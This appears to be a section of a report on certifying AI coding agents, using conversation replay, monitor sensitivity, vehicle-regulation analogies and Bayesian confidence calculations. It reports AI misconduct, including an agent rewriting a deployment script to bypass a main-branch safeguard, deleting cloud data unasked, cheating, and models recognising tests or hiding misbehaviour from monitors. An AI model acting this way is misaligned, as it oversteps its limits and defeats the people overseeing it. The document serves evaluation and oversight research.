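Assume that the audit finds any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour that should appear ten times on average is not common enough, because chance alone would bring it below ten about 46% of the time. The team wanted at most a 5% chance of missing anything, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times:

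P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 replies) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

With so many replies and such a low rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which meets this condition when the average count is about 20. The threshold is therefore 20 / 700,000, or 0.0029%.

The audit found no new behaviour, as predicted, but this threshold applies to the check after release. Before release, with about 200,000 replayed conversations, the same standard gives a threshold of 20 in 200,000, or 1 in 10,000 replies.

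The weakest assumption is that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears ten times. If detection required 100 occurrences, the threshold for 700,000 replies would rise to about 0.018%. Calculator hacking is weak evidence of the audit's sensitivity because it was the most common form of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test, run on the monitor for its employees' coding agents. The researchers removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and checked whether it still flagged cases of that kind. It gave 95% of the serious cases at least a moderate severity score, but rated fewer than half of them as serious. Human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious, so they could have missed many new problems that the monitor had flagged.

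### Where the errors come from

A replay can go wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from those that the new model will have. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old openings / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / real rate)

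All the rates are for GPT-5.4, and all except the real rate come from replay. The first ratio shows the effect of using old conversations, since nothing else differs. The second shows the effect of the simulated setting.

The replay setting caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for calculator hacking, was wrong by a factor of 21. With a perfect setting, the worst forecast for that model would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the setting must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking error. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users, a problem it has since fixed.

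Privacy measures can also distort a replay. OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from conversations made GPT-5.5 appear to fabricate facts more often than it did.

A company can cancel some of these errors by also replaying the old model. For example, replay forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce harassing content at a rate of 36.5 per 100,000, but the real rate was 63.4. Replaying GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 when that model's real rate was 56.0, so replay was finding too few cases. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion gives 36.5 × 56.0 / 37.6 = 54, which is much closer to the real rate. The correction can also make a forecast worse. For sexual content, it lowers the forecast from 92 to 81, when the real rate was 110.

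OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares replays of the old and new models in this way. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A company that wants to build a record of accurate forecasts therefore has to keep the old version of its simulation running until it has checked them.

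It also matters which conversations are replayed. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to the product's instructions may explain part of this. The team sampled conversations from long periods and concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been better.

### Replaying a coding agent

A company can't let an unreleased coding agent run commands on live systems, because the agent might cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The company usually can't recreate all those systems as they were when the conversations were recorded, either.

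Williams and colleagues used a second language model to write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex, and gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
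- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

Realism was measured by asking another model which of two continuations, one real and one simulated, was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

That result depends on the judge, which was based on GPT-5.4. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated continuation won only about 42% of the time. The original session is also least useful when the new agent acts differently from the old one. In the warning example, if a new release runs a forbidden migration, the original session has no recorded responses for the simulation to use, so the simulation is likely to be least realistic where the violation happens.

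There is some evidence that agent replays predict real behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions and found that the model took seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model.

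OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* objects that the highest rate in OpenAI's chart, about 0.25%, is a share of real coding tasks. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 tasks a day would have about 250 such cases.

For the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as serious, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of the Astra cases, the user asked for an emergency deployment from a branch other than main, but a safeguard allowed deployments only from main. Astra rewrote the deployment script to permit an exception. Very few scripted episodes would contain that exact conflict, and replay revealed it without anyone having to anticipate it.

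The fall from 73 to 34 is too large to be chance, but some of it could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor relies partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour substantially less often than earlier models' did.

### Do models recognise a replay?

Real conversations contain few of the signs that give away a scripted test. Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare GPT-5.2's real conversations with replays of them and with traditional evaluations.

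| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |
| The model writes that it may be in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

Most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. On all three measures, rates are slightly lower in replay than in real conversations. A reply in the online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that this is because models become suspicious when tools fail or files change unexpectedly, which happens less often in a replay without simulated tools.

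These results are for ordinary chat, and agents seem more likely to notice that they are being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from several models, so the simulation may not explain the whole difference. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so voiced suspicion does not explain its better result. OpenAI accepts in its latest overview of its methods that imperfectly simulated tool responses give replay the same problem as scripted tests.

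### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers need a substitute for the developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less often in 63.9% of comparisons, a little better than chance.

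This result is better than one might expect from conversations that are two or three years old and mostly short. About two thirds contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. None of the original conversations involved GPT-5.1, but replaying them still led it to use its browser as a calculator about as often as it did in real use.

An outsider usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which makes deception harder to detect. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest effect when the grader judged whether a model was concealing its uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

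A behaviour has to occur in about 0.003% of replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. The much larger errors mentioned earlier for agents make WildChat a poor basis for certifying a coding agent. An outsider would need a public collection of agent sessions, and someone with private data would have to check that forecasts made from it are accurate.

WildChat allows comparisons between companies, which can't share users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing program, and the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because Petri uses invented high-stakes situations, while WildChat consists of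 everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary quality, such as whether a model admits uncertainty.

The researchers also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead barely changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias. Other developers have not published corresponding rates from real use, so outsiders cannot check whether WildChat predicts their models' behaviour as well as it predicts that of OpenAI's models.

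### What replay cannot show

Replay stops after the new model's next reply, so it can't show how users would respond to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. This finding may not hold for long coding sessions, where a user who sees the agent hesitate might withdraw an earlier warning or repeat it more firmly.

The old model's actions also affect the starting point of every replay. If release 4.2 asked for permission before a risky step and the user agreed, release 4.3 starts with that permission, so the replay doesn't show whether it would have asked. The company can reduce this problem by starting some replays just after the warning first appears, before the old model has reacted to it.

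Recorded conversations also leave out new kinds of use. If release 4.3 can work unattended overnight, customers will give it jobs that nobody gave to release 4.2. The models in OpenAI's study were fairly similar to one another, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a big change in what a model can do. New tools, world events and seasonal changes can also make old conversations less representative.

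Replays also cannot reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI does not expect its current replays to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, but this would not help if the failure depends on a new ability that no recorded conversation requires.

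## How do certification schemes combine set tests with observation in use?

Car regulators combined laboratory tests with evidence from the road before anyone certified an AI agent. For emissions, they did this partly because a manufacturer had circumvented the laboratory test.

### Emissions: a fixed test and a car that recognised it

Until 2017, a new car type in Europe had to meet its emission limits only in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. American regulators used different sequences but the same kind of test. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise these tests from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road.

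Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in 2014 by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the laboratory test on rollers. Volkswagen then recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and they still emitted too much on the road. The company admitted to using test-detecting software in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next models.

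Three cars were enough because the excess was huge and appeared on nearly every trip. The warning example would need a much larger sample, because an agent that ignores warnings in 1 session in 1,000 would almost always show no failures in a sample as small as this.

Europe was already preparing a road test before the scandal and introduced it for new car types in September 2017. A tester drives the car for 90 to 120 minutes with measuring equipment on board, spending about a third of the test each in town, on country roads and on the motorway. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, which for a diesel meant 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU cut this allowance to 1.43 times in 2020 and 1.1 times in 2023. From 2019 it extended road tests to cars already in use, up to five years old or 100,000 kilometres, and let independent laboratories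 run them. Since September 2020, each country has also had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the year before.

The road test is still partly scripted, because it sets limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car can pollute more outside them. But the exact sequence of speeds is no longer known in advance, and people other than the manufacturer can test the cars that customers drive.

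### Automated driving: five kinds of evidence

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. Countries that accept the first, a Global Technical Regulation, are expected to bring it into their own law. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, governs approvals that countries recognise from one another. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but that was too early for Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

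The rules build on an approach that uses five kinds of evidence and a shared library of driving scenarios. DGITM, the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, explains what each is for in *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023).

| Evidence | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|
| Simulation | The system copes with a wide range of situations, including ones too dangerous to stage |
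| Track tests | The real vehicle handles selected ordinary and critical situations under controlled conditions |
| Road tests | The vehicle copes with real traffic, including things that are hard to score, such as courtesy and keeping traffic moving |
| Audit | The manufacturer has identified the hazards, designed for them and has sound processes for managing safety |
| Monitoring in use | The vehicle stays safe after release, and new situations reach the scenario library |

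Testers can use each kind of evidence to check another. For example, they run the same scenario in simulation and on the track. If the car brakes later on the track, they correct the simulation before relying on its other results. They need to do this only for a small, representative set of scenarios. The coding company could likewise run some of its episodes with both real and simulated tools.

DGITM also recommends drawing scenario parameters at random, so that manufacturers can't tune a system to a known set of tests. For example, a tester might decide on the day how wide a gap another car leaves when it cuts in. This costs more than rerunning fixed cases, but it would have made Volkswagen's approach harder. An outside tester of the coding agent could choose the warning's wording and its line in the build log just before the test. The company then couldn't tune the agent to particular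 episodes, though the agent may still recognise that it is being tested.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules require the manufacturer to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. Authorities may then demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. The manufacturer must also describe the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate, and investigate and report safety-relevant events after release. The rules set no maximum crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, quotes a session report in which the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group also says the rules give weight to safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

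The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's own rules for approving automated driving, adds the manufacturer's documentation and data from use to performance tests because the Commission considered the systems too complex for performance tests alone. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Making this comparison for deaths can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, as the mileage figures for self-driving cars showed. At the time of approval, the safety case therefore has to rest mostly on tests and engineering arguments.

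The effect of the draft UN regulation will vary by country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on how the draft should influence American rules. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into law.

### What AI schemes require

The European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) comes closest to the approval of cars. It requires high-risk systems, including systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, to undergo a conformity assessment before they go on the market. The provider does this assessment itself for most stand-alone systems. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for many products that already needed one. An ordinary coding agent is not on the high-risk list, so the company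 in the example would probably not need an assessment.

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the new dates in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were unfinished.

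AIUC-1 is a private certification for AI agents, so it is more relevant to the coding company. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that the scheme combines adversarial testing with an audit of policies and controls, which BSI offers. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the controls, including third-party tests at least every three months for harmful outputs and outputs beyond the agent's intended scope.

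Governments have also published testing guidance. The Australian government's *Statement 26* and *Statement 27* apply to its agencies. Singapore AISI advises evaluators inside and outside companies. In the United States, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI.

| Scheme | Who writes the episodes | Must anyone justify coverage? | Use of live data | What triggers retesting |
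|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, and sometimes an outside body | The provider fixes suitable metrics and thresholds in advance | The provider collects performance data throughout the system's life | A substantial modification, or the end of an outside body's certificate |
| AIUC-1 | Third parties that the company appoints | Tests follow a list of risks | Monitoring, user feedback and alerts for human review | Three months at most |
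| Australia | The agency, with testers and developers partly independent | Agencies should define a measure and trace tests to requirements and risks | Agencies should document how much real-world testing they did and why they chose those cases | Agencies must test that the system logs changes, which gives them a basis for deciding |
| Singapore | The evaluator | Evaluators map categories first, then pick cases from each | Comparison with user logs, and monitoring after release | A schedule and triggers that the evaluator sets |
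| NIST framework | The organisation or its assessors | Organisations document how far results generalise | Monitoring in production | The organisation decides |

None of these schemes sets a maximum failure rate in real use or requires a random sample large enough to estimate the rate. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires the provider's data to be good enough to evaluate continuing compliance. A random sample of graded sessions would meet that requirement, but a good system of logs and incident reports might too. The alerts in AIUC-1 help stop harm, but they select the sessions that look dangerous. A company that counted violations only in those sessions could not work out how common violations are or how many the alerts miss.

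The Australian guidance goes furthest on coverage. *Statement 26* recommends, but does not require, that agencies use combinatorial testing where full testing is impossible, identify the limits of their coverage measures, and consider the statistical significance of results. The mandatory parts concern bias in the testing process and how to decide whether a test passes, including whether to repeat a case several times. An agency could therefore meet those requirements with a suite that omits build-log warnings.

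Singapore AISI is more specific about realism. It says evaluators should access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored memory, and should compare their synthetic test data with real logs. Where no absolute threshold exists, they can compare a system with its earlier versions or with people doing the same job. The coding agent is easy to compare with its previous release, but this test would allow a bad agent to stay on the market as long as each release was slightly better than the last.

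The three months between AIUC-1 tests are short for product certification, but a company that updates its agent weekly would ship about a dozen releases in that time. The security executive Lenny Zeltser sees the scheme as starting the same process that earlier security certifications went through, when auditors, vendors and buyers took several cycles to work out what a certificate was worth.

### Adding up the two kinds of evidence

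These schemes collect several kinds of evidence but rely on judgement to combine them. In 2011, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference, a method for combining evidence about safety-critical software by calculation.

Ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for every possible failure rate, which an assessor can rarely justify. The conservative version needs only one statement about the rate, and then uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with that statement.

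Suppose the suite and the agent's design give an assessor 90% confidence that the agent violates warnings in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions. The company wants to certify a limit of 1 in 10,000. Write θ for the starting confidence (0.9), ε for the rate it concerns (0.00001) and b for the limit (0.0001). In the least favourable case, the 90% sits exactly at ε, because any lower rate would make clean sessions more likely. The other 10% sits just above b, where the certificate is false but clean sessions are still as likely as they can be. After n clean sessions, the confidence that the rate is at most b is then at least

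θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For 10,000 clean sessions, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.905 and (1 − b)ⁿ about 0.368. The formula gives 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or about 96%. The result depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Starting confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Confidence in 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean sessions | Clean sessions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 85% | 23,300 |
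| 80% | 91% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 96% | 8,300 |

With live data alone, an assessor needs 30,000 clean sessions to reach 95% confidence, which means that an agent at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. The percentages in the table are instead probabilities that the claim is true, given the assessor's prior opinion. An assessor who starts at 50% needs slightly more than 30,000 clean sessions to reach 95% on that measure.

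#### Where does the 90% come from?

The obvious objection is that the starting confidence is itself hard to justify. From clean sessions alone, an assessor would need about 230,000 to be 90% confident in a limit of 1 in 100,000, so the suite and the design have to replace a very large sample. The suite can't do this alone. If it leaves out 1.5% of sessions, as in the earlier example, the agent would have to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,500 of those to meet the limit, and the suite provides no evidence about them.

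A developer's record could help. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for past releases, eight earlier releases that all met the 1-in-100,000 target would justify 90% confidence that the next one will too. But someone would first have to show that each of the eight met the target.

A more practical argument relies on a separate safeguard, such as a permission check that runs outside the model and blocks forbidden commands. Suppose the company replays 3,000 whole sessions and the agent never attempts a violation, which supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 on attempts. It then uses trap episodes to provoke 300 attempts, and the check blocks them all, which supports a limit of 1 in 100 on attempts that get through. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 on successful violations. If the assessor treats each limit as 95% certain, the chance that either is wrong is at most 10%, so the combined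 limit is at least 90% certain.

This argument assumes that the 300 attempts resemble those the agent would make in real use. A trap episode may lead the agent to type an obvious deletion command, while in real use it might write a script that deletes the data indirectly, which the check doesn't recognise. The argument also assumes that the replay represents current use. Still, the assessor can examine these assumptions one by one, which is easier than arguing about a 90% figure on its own.

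The two kinds of evidence can also share a flaw. If the same grader judges the live sessions and misses half of all violations, 10,000 apparently clean sessions raise the confidence from 90% to only about 93%. If the grader missed violations in the replay too, the starting 90% was too high.

A single live violation reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. The assessor said only that the violation rate was at most 1 in 100,000, which is consistent with believing that the agent never fails, and one violation disproves that belief. If the assessor had instead put the whole 90% at a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, one violation in 10,000 sessions would leave the guaranteed confidence at about 69%. A company that wants to allow for an occasional violation therefore needs to justify a minimum rate above zero in advance, or use an ordinary sampling plan.

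### Releasing in stages

A company with some evidence from tests can collect the rest while few users are exposed. The EU did something similar with fully automated vehicles, at first allowing approval only in small series of at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the EU lifted the limit for automated valet parking in March 2026.

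The cap limits harm but doesn't guarantee enough evidence. If each of 1,500 cars drove 30,000 miles a year, they would cover 45 million miles, well over the 3.9 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for reported injuries. The same fleet would need about six years to reach their figure for deaths. The EU said it lifted the limit on valet parking because the technology was ready and compatible rules on steering and braking existed. It did not tie the decision to a measured failure rate.

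The coding company can base the size of each stage on the number of clean sessions so far. After n sessions without a violation, it can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n, which is the zero-failure bound. If the next stage has k times as many sessions, the expected number of violations in it is below about 3k at the same confidence level. Doubling the total number of sessions means k = 1, so the company should expect at most three violations in the next stage. Multiplying the total by ten means k = 9, which raises the limit to 27. A company that starts with 1,000 sessions and doubles the total at each stage passes 30,000 after five doublings.

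The calculation depends on early users resembling later ones. Volunteers who sign up for new releases may be experts who write clear warnings and check every command. Choosing accounts at random from all customers avoids this problem, as long as customers can refuse and few do. The company also has to grade each stage before starting the next, because an unnoticed violation will not stop the rollout.

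### Which changes end a certificate?

A certificate applies to a particular system and a particular pattern of use. When one of these changes, some of the evidence may still be good:

| What changes | What the company usually has to measure again | What it may be able to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The model | All failure rates, in tests and in use | The episodes, the usage distribution and the uncovered share |
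| Standing instructions | The same, unless tests show that the change has no effect | The same |
| Tools or permissions | Failure rates in sessions that can use the new tool, and coverage | Failure rates in sessions that can't |
| A safeguard, which a customer switches off | Rates of completed violations | Rates of attempted violations, if the company counted them |
| Users or their tasks | The overall rate | Failure rates within each kind of situation |
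| The grader | Any comparison with earlier rates | The recorded sessions, which the new grader can judge again |

The wording of a claim affects whether it stays true when usage changes. If customers start writing twice as many warnings, a limit of 1 in 10,000 sessions may no longer hold, but a limit of 1 in 500 sessions with a warning still can. The second limit also fails if the new warnings appear mostly in build logs.

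Regulators have broadly similar rules for deciding when a changed system needs a new assessment. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning, the provider can describe certain changes in the first assessment, and these then don't count as substantial modifications. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices with AI submit a plan that sets out the intended changes, how they will test each one and what risks it brings. Under the European Commission's rules for automated vehicles, the manufacturer gives the software relevant to approval its own identification number, so that an authority can tell which version it approved.

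The coding company could write such a plan for its weekly updates. Fixing a typing error in the instructions might require only a rerun of the suite, while a new model would require fresh live sessions. But a change that looks small can have a large effect on a language model's behaviour. In the tests by Stamatis and colleagues, one extra sentence in the user's request multiplied a model's rate of harmful responses by ten. Between two adjacent versions of Claude Fable, the effect of mentioning a benchmark went from slight to large. The plan should therefore sort changes by their measured effect on behaviour.

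#### Carrying evidence over to a new release

Discarding the old evidence with every update seems wasteful, especially if the new release does as well as the old one on every test episode. Conservative Bayesian inference can give that evidence some weight. Suppose release 4.2 has completed 300,000 clean sessions, and the assessor is therefore 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. A paired comparison and a review of the changes give 90% confidence that release 4.3 is no worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can start with 85% confidence that release 4.3 also fails in at most 1 in 100,000 sessions. Release 4.3 then needs about 13,400 clean sessions of its own for the assessor to be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

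The saving depends on the old release having been much better than the limit. If the assessor knew only that release 4.2 met the limit of 1 in 10,000, ε would equal b in the formula, and clean sessions would never raise confidence above its starting level. In the least favourable case, the true rate would be almost exactly at the limit whether or not the claim was true, so the assessor could not use live data to check the claim.

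The 90% figure for "no worse" needs as much scrutiny as the earlier one. In OpenAI's study, provoked failure rates predicted the direction of real changes poorly, though the test of heeding warnings did better. Replay would be stronger evidence because it uses customers' own situations. An assessor could also check how often past versions that seemed no worse before release proved worse afterwards.

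#### When nothing has changed

Certificates also need an expiry date to account for changes that the company doesn't control or notice, such as customers finding new uses, outside services altering their responses and attackers learning. The coding agent's certificate in the earlier example lasts one month, while a certificate from an outside body under the 2024 text of the AI Act can last up to four years for stand-alone high-risk systems and five for those in products.

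A company can base the period on how quickly its use of the agent changes. Suppose that each month another 0.3% of sessions involve a kind of job that was absent from the evidence, and that the agent might ignore warnings in 1 in 100 of them. The violation rate could then rise by 0.3 per 10,000 sessions every month. If the company had shown a rate of at most 0.5 in 10,000 at the start, the rate could reach the limit of 1 in 10,000 in about seven weeks. The company can estimate the 0.3% by matching new sessions to its existing episodes each month, but the 1 in 100 remains an assumption until it grades some of the new jobs.
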